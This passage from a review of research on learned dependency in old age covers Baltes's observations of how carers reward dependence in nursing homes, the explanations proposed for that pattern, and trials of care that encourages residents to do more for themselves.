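In all three Pennsylvania homes, residents did more of their self-care independently than dependently. This suggests that attention was not the only thing that kept them washing and dressing themselves, since those whom everyone ignored would otherwise have stopped. Barton and colleagues suggested that the activity itself might be rewarding, or that people other than staff might be rewarding it. After the 1983 study found no sign of help from other people, Baltes proposed that self-care sustains itself by chaining.

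In a chain, each step rewards the one before it and is the cue for the next. Lukas gives the example of a woman who puts on face cream. The cream is a pleasant end to washing her face, and it also reminds her to comb her hair, so no one else has to tell her.

The sequences fit this idea. After an independent act, the most likely next event was another independent act by the same person. In the home that Barton and colleagues studied, the chance of another independent act stayed above its base rate for all ten steps they analysed, or about 100 seconds.

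Carers' apparent lack of response to independent acts may have been partly a result of how observers coded behaviour. Because they coded it in ten-second steps, a woman who combed her hair for a minute would be recorded as acting independently six times, and a carer who praised her once at the end would seem to have ignored most of those acts. In the 1987 study, the Berlin observers therefore marked whether each act was new or a continuation of the last one. New acts were significantly more common, which indicated that residents were moving from one task to another and that the lack of response was not just a matter of carers waiting for them to finish.

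This shows that acts of self-care come in runs, but not that each act rewards the one before it. People who have washed and dressed in the same order for 70 years may do so out of habit. Self-care also has its own rewards, such as being clean or no longer hungry, which remain even when staff ignore it. A carer who washes a resident whatever she does removes more of the reward than one who ignores her, because being clean no longer depends on the resident's own effort. Staff who stepped in to help residents who were managing may therefore have weakened self-care more than staff who ignored them, though no one compared the two over time.

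### Old people at home and children in homes

A nursing home has fixed mealtimes, shared bedrooms and one routine for everybody, so the scripts might come from the institution. Baltes and Wahl (1992) tested this in *The dependency-support script in institutions* by extending the observations to private homes. They watched the morning care of 22 old people in Germany who had help from relatives or a home-care service. They were as old on average as the nursing-home residents in the earlier studies, and about as many died within two years, so the two groups were probably about equally frail.

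Dependent and independent self-care were about equally common in the private homes, but carers supported dependence about four times as often as independence. As in the institutions, they most often responded to dependent acts by supporting dependence. After an independent act, they encouraged independence more often than usual, which the earlier studies had seldom found, but they helped far more often than they encouraged independence. The pattern didn't vary with the old person's age, sex or need for care.

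Baltes and Wahl described unwanted help after an independent act as a kind of punishment, but observations over a short period can't show whether the help made old people act independently less often. A mother whose daughter takes the hairbrush from her hand may be annoyed, or she may enjoy having her hair brushed.

The balance of carers' responses was surprisingly similar in places where old people behaved very differently.

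| Setting | Independent acts for each dependent act | Support for dependence, for each case of support for independence |
|---|---|---|
| Single ward in Pennsylvania, 1980 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Second Pennsylvania home, 1980 | 1.4 | Almost 4 |
| Third Pennsylvania home, 1983 | About 6 | About 4 |
| Private homes in Germany, 1992 | About 1 | About 4 |

If carers adjusted their help to what people did for themselves, the right-hand column should be much lower where the left-hand one is high. It is somewhat lower on the single ward, but not in the third home. The comparison is rough, because it covers only four settings and only the 1983 figures include fellow residents. The table leaves out the Berlin homes because so many of the partners there were residents.

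Baltes suspected that the scripts had more to do with the age of the people in care than with institutions. In 1985 she and two colleagues used the same coding system in two Berlin children's homes. They watched 20 children, whose average age was about 12 in one home and about 9 in the other. The children spent most of their time on constructive activity, and staff and other children mostly responded by supporting it. Dependent self-care also brought help, but it was much less common and usually began with a child asking for something.

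Children went along with what their partners did, as the old people had, but their partners also matched their responses to everything the children did, encouraging them when they did something for themselves and helping when they asked for help. In the nursing homes, only the old people had adapted so consistently to the other side's behaviour.

Baltes concluded that people expect the old to be incompetent, but the comparison with children doesn't separate age from frailty. Children of 9 or 12 can wash and dress themselves, and people expect them to become more capable, whereas most of the old people needed some care and were likely to need more. Staff in a children's home also have the job of bringing children up, so praise for brushing one's teeth is normal there, but it can insult a woman of 80. Adults usually take no notice when other adults wash, so some of what observers coded as ignoring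 independence may have been good manners.

A better test of whether age matters would compare old people with younger adults who had similar disabilities and lived in similar institutions. The developmental psychologist Thomas Kindermann, one of Baltes's co-workers in Berlin, added a different comparison in 1993 by observing mothers and small children at home. The mothers adjusted their responses to how well the child could already do a task. This shows that people who give a lot of care can adjust it to a person's ability, although a mother has only one or two children to watch and wants them to need her less.

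### Ability and the passage of time

Baltes's observers recorded residents' behaviour but not their abilities. When a carer did up a resident's buttons, observers used the same code whether the resident had strong fingers or severe arthritis. The studies therefore never directly measured how much of the help was unnecessary.

Two of the results suggest that some of the help was unnecessary. In the second Pennsylvania home and in private homes, carers often helped people who had just done something for themselves and so could do at least that much. The sequences were also similar for people who needed a lot of care and people who needed less, whereas we would expect them to differ if carers were matching their help to each person's needs. But the samples were small, and the nursing-home studies had excluded the most disabled residents, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

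Because of the exclusions, Baltes's results also provide little evidence about people with advanced dementia, who have since become a large part of the nursing-home population. Hoek and colleagues help to fill this gap with their observations of 55 residents in the Netherlands, all of whom had dementia. Staff took over tasks regardless of what these residents could do, which suggests that a similar habit still existed in 2019, in another country and among people whom Baltes would often have left out.

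*The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) cites Baltes's study with Wahl as strong evidence that carers often treat old people as needing help whether or not they do. It adds that this treatment may create new needs. Baltes's observations support the first claim fairly well but not the second, because none of the studies followed people to see whether those who got more unneeded help lost more ability.

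In the 1983 study, the closest thing to a test of the theory, residents' behaviour hardly changed over six months. The theory predicts that residents should become more dependent over time if carers reward dependence every morning. People who had lived in the home for years were also no more dependent than those who had arrived within the past year. Baltes and her colleagues had expected at least the newcomers to change.

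Several explanations could reconcile this with learned dependency. Even the newest residents had been there for two months, and someone who gets the same response several times a day might learn from it within a few weeks. The residents who became most dependent may have died or moved to a hospital, leaving less dependent people among the long-term residents. Or residents' habits of self-care may have been strong enough to withstand years of rewards for dependence. But the results are equally consistent with carers' responses having little lasting effect on what residents do.

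To find out, researchers would have to measure what people can do before they move into a home or start receiving help, record how their carers respond, and test them again a year or two later. Baltes and Wahl proposed following old people over time to see whether they act independently less often when others respond with unwanted help.

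## Why carers reward dependence, and what dependence gives back, 1986–2007

Margret Baltes distinguished the dependence she observed in residents from helplessness in Seligman's sense. In the original theory, a helpless dog has learned that nothing it does affects the shock. A resident who lets a carer wash her has found a way to get company and attention. Dependent self-care got residents a response more reliably than anything else they did. Baltes concluded that it gave them indirect control over the people around them, and that they had no other way of getting that control.

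Residents who chatted or read also got a response, but only some of the time. Occasional rewards can make a behaviour very persistent, so they may have been enough to keep residents chatting. Baltes argued that a resident who wanted company at once couldn't count on getting it by picking up a newspaper.

### How both can affect the same person

Lukas illustrates the difference between learned helplessness and learned dependency with an imaginary woman whose carers don't let her keep her own medicine. They bring her pills when their work allows, sometimes an hour before a meal and sometimes ten minutes before. If she asks for them, she may get them immediately or be scolded. She can't make the pills come at the right time, so she may give up trying to look after her health, which is learned helplessness. In learned dependency, the carers are friendly when she has waited quietly and ignore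 or criticise her when she tries to take charge, so she learns that they reward waiting.

The same carers can teach her both lessons on the same morning, as these invented numbers show.

| What she wants | Chance if she asks | Chance if she waits quietly | Contingency of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her pills at the right time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A friendly word from the carer | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |

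Asking for her pills doesn't change when the woman gets them. If nothing else she does changes it either, she has no control over the timing. But she has a lot of control over how friendly the carer is, and she uses it by keeping quiet, though an observer would see only that she is sitting still.

The two problems need different remedies. If carers became friendlier when she asked, she would have less reason to keep quiet, but her pills would still come at the wrong time. To overcome her helplessness about the pills, she would have to learn that asking gets them to her on time. Helplessness should also carry over to new situations more than learned dependence does. The dogs stayed passive in a new place, but a woman who has only learned what pleases the staff should still speak up when her daughter visits.

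Baltes's own data raise a problem for her account. If residents had found a way to summon company, we would expect them to use it, but those in Berlin seldom asked for help and mostly did what others told them to do. They may have had a weaker kind of control, in which cooperating kept the carer with them and refusing would have made her leave. The observations can't show whether this was so, because residents rarely refused and observers didn't record what residents expected to happen.

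### Low expectations of old people

Baltes suspected that carers see old people as weak and incompetent, and so help with any need, real or supposed. Her colleague Hans-Werner Wahl asked carers and the people they looked after to explain the pattern that observers had found, and published the results in 1991. The carers attributed dependent behaviour to the old people, who they said were too passive, and independent behaviour to their own good care. The old people blamed the carers for the dependence and credited themselves with the independence. Since each side took the credit and blamed the other, we can't tell from their answers who was right. But a carer who thinks residents are simply passive has little reason to examine her own behaviour.

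In 1984, Kahana and Kiyak found that American carers with strong stereotypes of old people, whether negative or positive, were more inclined to foster dependence when responding to a written scenario. A carer who thinks old people are sweet and frail may take over as readily as one who thinks they are useless. But the carers' answers did not reliably match what observers saw them do.

Custers, Kuin and colleagues (2011), in *Need support and wellbeing during morning care activities*, filmed residents of four Dutch nursing homes three times each, with different carers, and rated how far the carers supported residents' needs for closeness, autonomy and a sense of competence. Residents with more severe impairments got more of this support. Carers therefore evidently notice differences between residents, which would be unexpected if they treated all old people as incompetent. The finding is consistent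 with Baltes's view that dependence is rewarded, but carers were also encouraging autonomy in people who needed a lot of help, which her dependency-support script would not predict. More highly educated carers and those in more senior jobs gave more support.

### Baby talk and the communication predicament

Researchers who studied how people talk to the old found a similar pattern. In 1981 the psychologist Linnda Caporael reported that 22 per cent of carers' sentences to residents in an American nursing home were baby talk, with the high pitch, exaggerated melody and simple words that adults use with small children. Other researchers later found baby talk in Dutch, British and German homes. In 1983 Caporael and two colleagues found that carers who rated residents' abilities low were more likely to believe that residents liked being spoken to this way, so these carers may have meant it kindly.

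By 1986 the psychologist Ellen Ryan and her colleagues had proposed an explanation, which they called the communication predicament of ageing. People normally adjust their speech to their listener, for example by speaking slowly to a foreigner, but they often rely on expectations that may be wrong. In Ryan's model, a younger person meets an old woman and notices her grey hair, or that she lives in a nursing home. This brings to mind a stereotype of old people as deaf and muddled, so he speaks loudly and simply and sticks to easy subjects. This gives her little chance to say anything interesting. She may start to avoid such conversations, or behave as he expects. Either way she gets less practice and loses confidence, so she seems a little more like the stereotype to the next visitor.

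Evidence supports most of these steps individually. In 1994 Kemper recorded carers in a nursing home and course leaders at a centre for older people. Both groups used shorter and simpler sentences with old people than with younger ones. They simplified their speech about as much for healthy old people at the centre as for residents with cognitive impairments, so they were apparently adjusting to the listeners' age rather than to how well they understood.

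Surroundings also affect how patronisingly people speak to the old. In 1998, Hummert and colleagues asked people to record persuasive messages for two imaginary old women, one despondent and the other lively and successful. Of the messages to the despondent woman, 42 per cent were patronising when she was at home and 53 per cent when she was in hospital. For the lively woman, the figures were 30 and 47 per cent. Her advantage therefore shrank from 12 percentage points at home to 6 in hospital.

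Patronising speech also affects what other people think of the listener. La Tourette and Meeks found in 2000 that observers thought less of a carer who talked down to an old person, but also rated the old person as less competent. Objecting firmly may not help, because observers in another experiment thought it was rude. Replying with a joke seemed to work better.

There is less evidence about the harm to old people. Kemper and Harden reported in 1999 that old people rated their own ability to communicate lower after someone had spoken to them in a patronising way. In 1996, O'Connor and Rigby found that those who often heard baby talk had lower self-esteem, but only if they disliked it, and people with low self-esteem may attract more baby talk. None of these studies followed the same people all the way from a visitor's low expectations to a real loss of ability.

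Ryan and Baltes agreed that such treatment makes old people less active, but they gave different reasons. In Ryan's model, the old person stops believing she has any control, which resembles helplessness. Baltes put more weight on what the old person can gain by complying.

### The job of helping

Carers may take over because helping is their job, whatever they think of old people. In 1983 Baltes and Skinner acknowledged that rules about how to act in a particular place could be enough to produce this behaviour. A nurse has a task to finish, and patients of any age are expected to let her finish it.

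In an experiment published in 1993, Reichert had carers of old people and child-care workers each help an old woman, secretly working with the experimenter, to solve a problem. The carers more often stepped in and physically did part of the task, while the child-care workers more often gave her hints and let her do it herself. Both groups were helping an old woman, so her age alone can't explain the difference. Their training might, since child-care workers learn to raise children to be independent, but the people who choose the two professions may also differ to begin with.

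Role can't be the whole explanation either. Doctors have much the same role with every patient, but Greene and colleagues found in 1986 that doctors were less patient and respectful with older patients and involved them less in decisions.

### Hurry and fear of accidents

Carers usually give lack of time as their reason, as the nursing assistants in Hunan did. Becker and Meifort followed newly qualified German carers of old people through the 1990s. In 1996 the carers said they each looked after 15 people, up from 11 in 1993. By 1997 the figure was 17, which the researchers estimated left about 20 minutes for each person. Two thirds of the work that carers skipped for lack of time was conversation and emotional support, and about a quarter was care that encourages people to do things themselves. These figures come from the carers, who had an interest in stressing their workload.

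German carers knew they were supposed to preserve or restore people's abilities. The law had required this since the mid-1990s, and training courses taught it. Yet in 2000, health insurers' inspectors still listed care that makes people passive among the most common faults in German nursing homes.

Hurry could lead carers to take over in two ways. The simpler one is that dressing someone is faster than watching her dress. Taking over rewards the carer immediately by ending the wait, while any benefit from a resident who can still dress herself next year comes later, perhaps to a different carer. Hurry could also make carers rely on stereotypes. The German psychologists Fritz Strack and Roland Deutsch proposed in 2004 that a fast, impulsive system and a slow, reflective one compete to control behaviour. Lukas applies this to a carer who sees a white-haired woman slumped in a wheelchair with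 a pot of yoghurt. The impulsive system links the woman's appearance with helplessness and prompts the carer to put a spoonful in her mouth. The reflective system can draw on the carer's training and prompt the carer to encourage the woman to feed herself, but it needs attention that a hurried carer may not have.

Hurry is a better explanation for why carers take over than for why they ignore independence, since a word of praise takes only seconds. It also doesn't easily explain why carers in the private homes that Baltes and Wahl observed supported dependence about as disproportionately as those in some of the institutions. A daughter looking after only her mother has more time than a nurse with 17 residents, although the daughter may also have a job, and some of the carers in that study worked for home-care services.

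Carers also have reason to fear accidents. A carer may have to explain a resident's fall to a manager and an angry family, but nobody has to explain it when a resident slowly loses the ability to walk to the washbasin because someone always brings her the water. So a carer could take over even if she thought the resident was very capable. The staff in Toronto who tied people into chairs were trying to prevent falls. Baltes's observers did not record motives, though, so her studies can't show how much of carers' everyday help came from such fears. If fear matters a lot, we would expect carers to take over more in bathing and walking than in tasks like buttoning a blouse, where a mistake does no harm.

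### Testing carers with an imaginary resident

Lukas wanted to know whether the dependency-support script is universal or depends on the carer and the conditions. Making real carers rush to see what happened to residents would be impractical and hardly ethical, so she used written scenes. In one of them, Frau Müller is standing at her wardrobe with her blouse half undone, trying to get a clean one off its hanger. Something has fallen on the floor. The carer comes in to change the bed, and they greet each other. In one version Frau Müller then goes back to the blouse, and in the other she lets her arms drop and sighs.

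In the first experiment, Lukas asked 172 students at the University of Trier to imagine that they were helpers in a nursing home or hospital. Each student read four scenes about Frau Müller, which covered washing, dressing, eating and setting a radio alarm. She was managing by herself in two scenes and giving up in the other two, and the team was well staffed in two and short-staffed in two. For about a third of the students, she was 80 and in a nursing home. For the others, she was in hospital and either 80 or 40. This allowed Lukas to separate the effect of age from that of the institution, which Baltes's comparison with children's homes had not done.

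The students rated how likely they were to react in various ways. These are their average ratings, where a higher number means more likely.

| Reaction | Well staffed | Short-staffed | She carries on | She gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support her independence | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Support her dependence | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Give her attention | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Ignore her | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

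The students followed Baltes's script only slightly. They were somewhat more likely to take over when Frau Müller gave up, and to ignore her when she carried on. But overall they intended to support independence more than dependence. Carers in most of Baltes's studies did the reverse, often by about four to one.

Hurry mostly made students less willing to encourage Frau Müller. It hardly increased their willingness to take over, and the small rise could easily be chance. In these answers, a rushed carer pays less attention to the resident overall.

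Age had a weaker effect than Baltes's theory suggests. Students were slightly more inclined to take over for the patient of 80 than for the patient of 40, but this difference too could be chance. They criticised the older woman more and ignored the younger one more. Hurry did not increase the difference in how they treated the two women, although it should have if it worked by making students rely on stereotypes. Students with more negative views of old age were more willing to support an old woman's dependence, but the correlation was only 0.22, so these views accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation.

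For the second experiment, Lukas gave similar scenes to professional carers from three nursing homes and a hospital in Trier, and analysed 214 carers' answers. Each carer now read about either a well-staffed or a short-staffed team. The nursing-home carers read about a resident of 80, and the hospital carers about a patient of 80 or 40. The professionals also expressed fairly strong intentions to support independence, but these were weaker in carers who had read about a short-staffed team and in those who described themselves as less patient. The results did not clearly confirm that carers reserve the script for old people, or that a negative view of ageing strengthens it. Nursing-home carers were more willing than hospital carers to encourage an old woman's independence.

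Lukas measured only intentions, so her experiments can't show that carers had abandoned the script by 2007, though practice could have improved in the 20 years since Baltes's Berlin studies. Professional carers know which answer their training favours, and Kahana and Kiyak had found that carers' answers were a poor guide to what they did. The nursing-home carers who took part may also have been unusually conscientious, because fewer than half of the questionnaires came back and nearly a quarter of those were unusable.

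The written scenes may also understate the effect of hurry. Someone who reads in a questionnaire that her team is short-staffed still has time to think. If real hurry works by taking that time away, imagining it should have much less effect. Yet even imagined hurry weakened good intentions in two quite different groups, which is the best reason here to think that staffing matters. The experiments gave less support to the explanation Baltes had put first, the carers' low opinion of old people.

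### Dependence as a sensible choice

In 1988 Baltes argued that dependence could be part of ageing well. Two years later she and her husband, the psychologist Paul Baltes, set out a general theory called selective optimization with compensation. In this theory, people who are losing strength select the goals that matter most to them, optimize by putting more time and practice into those goals, and compensate for what they have lost by using other means, which can include other people's help. Macmillan's *14.4 Options and Services for the Frail Elderly*, part of a textbook, describes the same progression, from concentrating on essential activities to relying on others for daily needs.

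In Lukas's example, an old person hands all her official paperwork to someone else so that she has time to read literature. The same reasoning can apply to washing and dressing. Suppose they take a woman 50 minutes on her own and leave her too tired for anything else that morning, but with a carer's help they take 15 and she can go to choir practice. If she loves singing and doesn't mind being dressed by someone else, she is right to accept the help. An observer using Baltes's codes would record her as dependent, and would record the same for a neighbour who lets the carer dress her for company and then sits in a chair until lunch.

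The two women differ in what they do with the time and strength they save. The observations give only a rough idea of how many residents resembled the singer. Baltes and her colleagues reported in *On the social ecology of dependence and independence in elderly nursing home* that about half of what residents did in the Pennsylvania home was passive, which doesn't suggest that many were saving their strength for something they loved. Residents of the first Berlin home were more active, so the argument is more plausible there. Some of the passive residents may also have needed the rest.

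The choice is riskier than it may look, because an ability that a person stops using may not come back. The singer can leave the choir and rejoin next year, but if she stops dressing herself for a year, she may no longer be able to do it. She will then need the carer even when she has no choir practice.

Baltes also saw that the theory requires the old person to decide which tasks to hand over, but the carers she observed supported dependence wherever it appeared, even in tasks a resident wanted to keep doing herself. Lukas describes an imaginary woman of over 90 who can't walk after a broken hip and needs help with washing and someone to push her wheelchair. She follows politics and reads difficult books, yet her doctors and carers make decisions about her treatment without properly consulting her.

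Carers can help more selectively. A resident with poor sight can go on feeding herself if the staff always arrange the food on her tray the same way. If a carer feeds her instead, she may lose the ability to guide a fork to her mouth. The carer has to ask which she prefers, because some people would rather be fed and save their strength for the afternoon.

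## Trials of care that leaves people more to do, 1994–2026

If carers' responses keep residents dependent, changing those responses should lead residents to do more for themselves. Baltes's observations couldn't show this, because frail residents do less and also get more help, and their illness might explain both. In a trial, researchers change what the carers do and see whether the residents change too.

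### A course for carers in Berlin

In 1994 Baltes, Neumann and Zank published a trial with carers from two Berlin nursing homes and a geriatric clinic. According to Lukas's description of the course, the carers spent ten group sessions learning about communication, ageing and how consequences change behaviour. Each carer then picked one resident and planned step by step how that person would relearn a task such as shaving. The researchers filmed the two working together and went through the recording with the carer. In two final sessions, the carers reported how their plans had gone and discussed how to fit such work into an ordinary day.

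Fourteen carers took the course and 13 did not. Observers watched both groups with residents for six weeks before and six weeks after the course, using Baltes's usual codes. Afterwards, the carers still supported dependence more often than they did anything else. But the trained carers did it significantly less than the untrained ones, and supported independence significantly more. Their residents also did significantly more self-care independently. Dependent self-care seemed to fall, but the change was not statistically significant.

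The observers also looked at what carers did straight after a resident's act. Trained carers became significantly less likely to step in when a resident was already looking after herself. They seemed to encourage such residents more and to help less after dependent acts, but neither change was significant.

Baltes and her colleagues concluded that the patterns they had recorded for years were causal, meaning that carers' responses affect what residents do. The trial supports that, but it is less clear that reinforcement was responsible. If it was, the important changes should have been more encouragement after independent behavior and less help after dependent behavior, but those were the two changes that were not statistically significant. The residents may have done more simply because carers stopped interrupting them, or because carers asked them to. With only 27 carers, the trial could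 easily have missed a real change in encouragement, so it can't rule out reinforcement either.

The trained carers' scores on a quiz about old age also rose, but the rise was only marginally significant. Their behaviour changed more clearly than their knowledge, so the film and the practice with one resident may have mattered more than the lessons.

### Morning care for people with severe dementia

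Baltes had left badly disoriented residents out of her observations. A trial published in 1999 involved 84 such residents in five Pittsburgh nursing homes. They had probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and scored an average of 6 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and thinking, which indicates severe dementia.

For five days, observers recorded the usual morning care. For the next five, each resident had care designed to find out which skills she still had and encourage her to use them. A carer might, for example, hand a woman her blouse the right way round instead of putting it on her. This care continued for another 15 days to turn the recovered skills into habits.

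Within the first five days of the new care, residents spent a larger share of the time dressing themselves, with or without some help. They also took more part in their care overall and were less disruptive. These gains lasted for the next three weeks, and carers spent a smaller share of each session physically helping.

The researchers argued that people this ill could not have relearned how to dress in five days, so the new care must have removed excess disability that the usual care had produced. All the residents had usual care first and the new care second, with no separate comparison group, but the argument is reasonably convincing because severe dementia doesn't normally improve in a week. The extra attention may have helped, though, and residents who spent more of the morning dressing themselves could not necessarily dress without help.

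The new care also took considerably more time. If it added ten minutes for each resident, a carer with six residents would need another hour every morning. So the carers who told interviewers that they took over because they were in a hurry were right that it saved time, at least with residents like these.

### Function-focused care

In 1987 the United States passed a law requiring that nursing-home residents reach and keep their highest level of function. *Function Focused Care Approaches* describes a philosophy of care with the same aim, in which staff find out what an old person can do and then help her do as much of it as possible. Barbara Resnick, a nursing researcher who has led much of the work, gives examples from hospitals in *The Quality of Nursing Care Provided to Patients Living with Dementia* (2023). A nurse walks a patient to the bathroom instead of bringing a bedpan, or shows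 her how to wash her face and has her do it. If the patient is totally dependent, the nurse guides her own hand to feed or bathe her.

Function-focused care acts on several causes of inactivity at once. A patient who walks to the bathroom, for example, uses her muscles, practises a skill and gets friendly attention for doing something herself. This is sensible care, but a good trial result doesn't show which of the causes mattered.

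Galik and colleagues tested a version for nursing-home residents with dementia. According to *Occupational Therapy Interventions to Improve the Quality of Life of Older Adults* (2024), the residents became more active, functioned better and had fewer falls.

More recent trials took place in hospitals. *The Impact of FFC-AC-EIT Upon Patient Outcomes* (Resnick, Boltz and Kuzmik, 2025) reports on 455 patients with dementia in 12 hospitals; FFC-AC-EIT is the programme's name. *Implementation of Function-Focused Care in the Hospital Setting* (Resnick and Boltz, 2025) explains that at hospitals chosen at random, a nurse helped staff to assess the surroundings, set goals for patients and keep one another motivated. The other hospitals received only education.

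Patients in both groups were functioning better and moving more by the time they left hospital. A month later, those from the hospitals with the full programme showed a statistically significant improvement in function of 5.6 points on the scale used. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.4 to 10.8, so the true gain may have been too small to notice. The evidence for more physical activity was stronger. Resnick and colleagues suggest that education alone may have helped the other patients, but people often regain some function as they recover from an acute illness, and the trial had no comparison hospitals without education.

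Staff often take over tasks from patients because they fear falls. Boltz (2025), in *Function-Focused Care and Its Association With Adverse Events*, found that patients who had the full programme fell no more often than the others one month or six months later. This doesn't prove the risk is exactly the same, but it greatly weakens fear of falls as a reason for taking over.

*Testing an Intervention to Improve Posthospital Outcomes in Persons Living With Dementia* (2023) reports another trial that involved relatives. They helped plan and give care in hospital, and nurses or other staff kept in touch by telephone for about six months after the patient went home. By then, the odds that a patient had returned to their earlier level of function were 2.4 times as high as with usual care (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.7). This is one of the larger effects in the field, and it makes sense that a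 relative who has stopped taking over the patient's tasks at home would have more influence than a nurse the patient knew for a week. But the trial covered only six hospital units, so other differences between the units could have contributed, as with the two floors in Connecticut.

*Function focused care approaches* covers 20 articles and finds their results broadly favourable. In *Effect, economic and process-evaluation of a generic function focused care program* (2022), however, Dutch researchers wrote that such programmes had often failed to change the behaviour of either carers or the people in their care, and they designed a new programme to do better.

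### A large trial in Dutch nursing homes

Dutch carers had room to change. *Process-evaluation alongside a cluster-randomized trial examining the effectiveness of the 'SELF-program'* (Bleijlevens, de Man-van Ginkel and colleagues, 2026) cites observations that staff in Dutch homes helped with daily activities or took them over more than 95 per cent of the time. They seldom just watched and stepped in if necessary. The figure includes help that residents needed, so it exaggerates the problem. But Hoek and colleagues found that staff also took over from residents who could have chosen for themselves.

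*How is autonomy supported for people with dementia* (2025), based on 24 interviews and eight observations, reports that staff and relatives wanted residents to have as much autonomy as possible. But health and safety restrictions limited it, as did routines meant to save time.

The new programme was called SELF, from the Dutch initials for self-reliance, autonomy, quality of life and functionality. Its trial involved 287 carers and 241 residents on 28 wards, half of which were randomly assigned to the training. The carers had seven sessions over 14 weeks. They discussed why they took over tasks from residents, set goals for their own residents and practised encouraging people in role-plays with an actor.

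*Effectiveness of the 'SELF-program' on nurses' activity encouragement behavior* (2024) reports the main results, and Bleijlevens and colleagues report the changes in carers' beliefs and intentions. The table gives each difference in favour of the trained wards, measured in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | After 3 months | Last follow-up |
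|---|---|---|
| How much carers encourage activity | 0.53 | 0.38 at 9 months |
| Carers' confidence that they can do it | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.37 at 9 months |
| Carers' intention to do it more | 0.28 | 0.05 at 9 months (not significant) |
| Residents' self-reliance | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.29 at 6 months (not significant) |

If the programme did nothing for residents, chance would still produce differences as large as these about seven times in a hundred. Vluggen, Metzelthin and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of the "SELF-Program" in Dutch Nursing Home Care*, concluded that the benefits did not carry over to residents. The 2024 paper puts more weight on the sign that residents of the trained wards were declining more slowly. The results are compatible with both interpretations, and with a benefit that a larger trial would have confirmed.

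In *A multi-center trial-based economic evaluation of the SELF-program*, Drost, van Mastrigt and colleagues (2025) explain that carers rated residents' self-reliance in 11 daily activities, scoring each from 1 (no problems) to 4 (only with someone's help). A resident who goes from needing help with dressing to managing it easily improves by three points. At six months, the confidence interval for the programme's effect ran from 3.2 points better to 0.1 worse. At best, then, the average resident kept or regained about one of the 11 activities.

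All these results come from questionnaires in which carers described their own behaviour and each resident's main carer rated the resident's self-reliance. Carers who had just spent 14 weeks learning to encourage independence would know which answers looked good, and this may have biased their responses. Baltes's trial was much smaller, but independent observers recorded the behaviour.

The training also reached fewer carers than planned. Trainers held 90 per cent of the sessions, but average attendance was only 60 per cent and fell over time. In one of the three organisations it was 50 per cent, and two wards there never finished the programme. The pandemic was partly to blame. Some carers kept taking over tasks, which they blamed on lack of time, too few staff or lack of motivation.

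But other carers said the new approach saved them time, because residents who did more for themselves left them free for other work. This seems to contradict the Pittsburgh trial, but both may be true, because a resident who makes her own sandwich needs nobody next to her, while a woman with severe dementia may need someone to stand by and prompt her as she does up each button.

Money may discourage homes from continuing the programme. Drost and colleagues estimated that it added €556 per resident to healthcare costs over six months. When they also counted unpaid help from relatives and friends, total costs were €584 lower than with usual care. A home could therefore pay for the training while families got most of the saving.

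### Reablement at home

Reablement is home care, usually lasting six to twelve weeks, that aims to help an old person do everyday tasks again. She sets the goals, and the workers do things with her instead of for her. Someone who wants to cook again after a fall might first sit and chop vegetables while the worker stands at the stove, then do the cooking herself a week or two later.

The Cochrane review *Time-limited home-care reablement services (up to 12 weeks) for supporting older adults* (2016) found only two suitable trials, one with 750 participants in Western Australia and one with 61 in Norway. Nine to twelve months after the start, people who had received reablement functioned slightly better than people with ordinary home care, by 0.3 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.53). But this figure came from only 249 people, and the reviewers rated its certainty as very low.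 They concluded that the evidence could neither support nor refute reablement.

Over two years in the Australian trial, people who had received reablement were 13 per cent less likely than the others to be approved for a higher level of personal care. Deaths and unplanned hospital stays were about as common in both groups. If the gain in function is real, it outlasted the service by months, whereas the gains from Brody's treatment for excess disability had not lasted that long. One possible reason is that a person who has relearned to cook can keep practising every day after the worker leaves.

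There has been much more research since then, but the findings are not much clearer. *Rehabilitation, reablement, and restorative care approaches in the aged care sector* (2025) covers 41 systematic reviews of 737 studies in total. Their reviewers rated the quality of those studies from very low to high, and only 14 of the reviews defined the kind of care they covered. *The evidence on outcomes of rehabilitation and reablement support* (2025), a British review of 19 studies, found that studies of reablement generally had weaker designs than the others. ARIIA, an Australian research centre for aged care, reports gains in daily activities and fewer hospital admissions among people living at home, but warns that several reviews rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

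Reablement often includes physiotherapy or occupational therapy as well, so improvement alone doesn't show that carers had been making someone dependent. A woman may cook again because her legs are stronger or because a therapist has found her a stool of the right height. Most of the research concerns people in their own homes, but *Reablement in Residential Aged Care (Re-RAC)* (2025) sets out a randomized trial in Swedish care homes, where residents usually have their own flats but still have difficulty influencing their daily lives.

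### How much disability comes from care

The Dutch residents began with an average score of 29.8 on a scale where 11 means no problems with anything, so they were 18.8 points from full self-reliance. The middle of the confidence interval at six months is a benefit of about 1.6 points, or roughly 8 per cent of that distance. The most favourable end is 3.2 points, or 17 per cent. Drost and colleagues used a different calculation and got 0.81 points, or 4 per cent. It is also possible that there was no benefit.

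These percentages measure what a training course achieved in six months, and the share of disability that care had caused could be much larger. The carers reported changing only moderately. Suppose a change of one standard deviation in carers' behaviour would improve residents' self-reliance by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong effect. Training that changed carers by 0.4 standard deviations would then improve residents' self-reliance by only 0.2 standard deviations. To detect such a small difference reliably, a simple trial needs about 400 people in each group, and usually more if it assigns whole wards. The Dutch trial had 115 residents in one group and 126 in the other.

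The trials with the clearest effects on self-care, in Berlin and Pittsburgh, worked closely with individuals. This is consistent with carers mattering a lot and group training changing them too little. But small trials run by enthusiastic researchers also tend to show bigger effects than large ones, partly because of chance and because successful trials are more likely to be published. The Berlin and Pittsburgh results may therefore exaggerate the real effects.

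Illness still seems to account for most of the disability in nursing homes. Even in Pittsburgh, where residents improved fastest, they went on needing help. *Physical rehabilitation for older people in long-term care*, another review of trials, concludes that exercise and therapy programmes may reduce disability but that the effects appear quite small. Nobody has found a way of treating residents that makes most of them independent, which one might expect to be possible if carers' behaviour were the main cause of their dependence. Care probably accounts for a modest share of disability on average, though the share may be much larger for some people, such as a resident who can dress herself but whose carers never give her the time.

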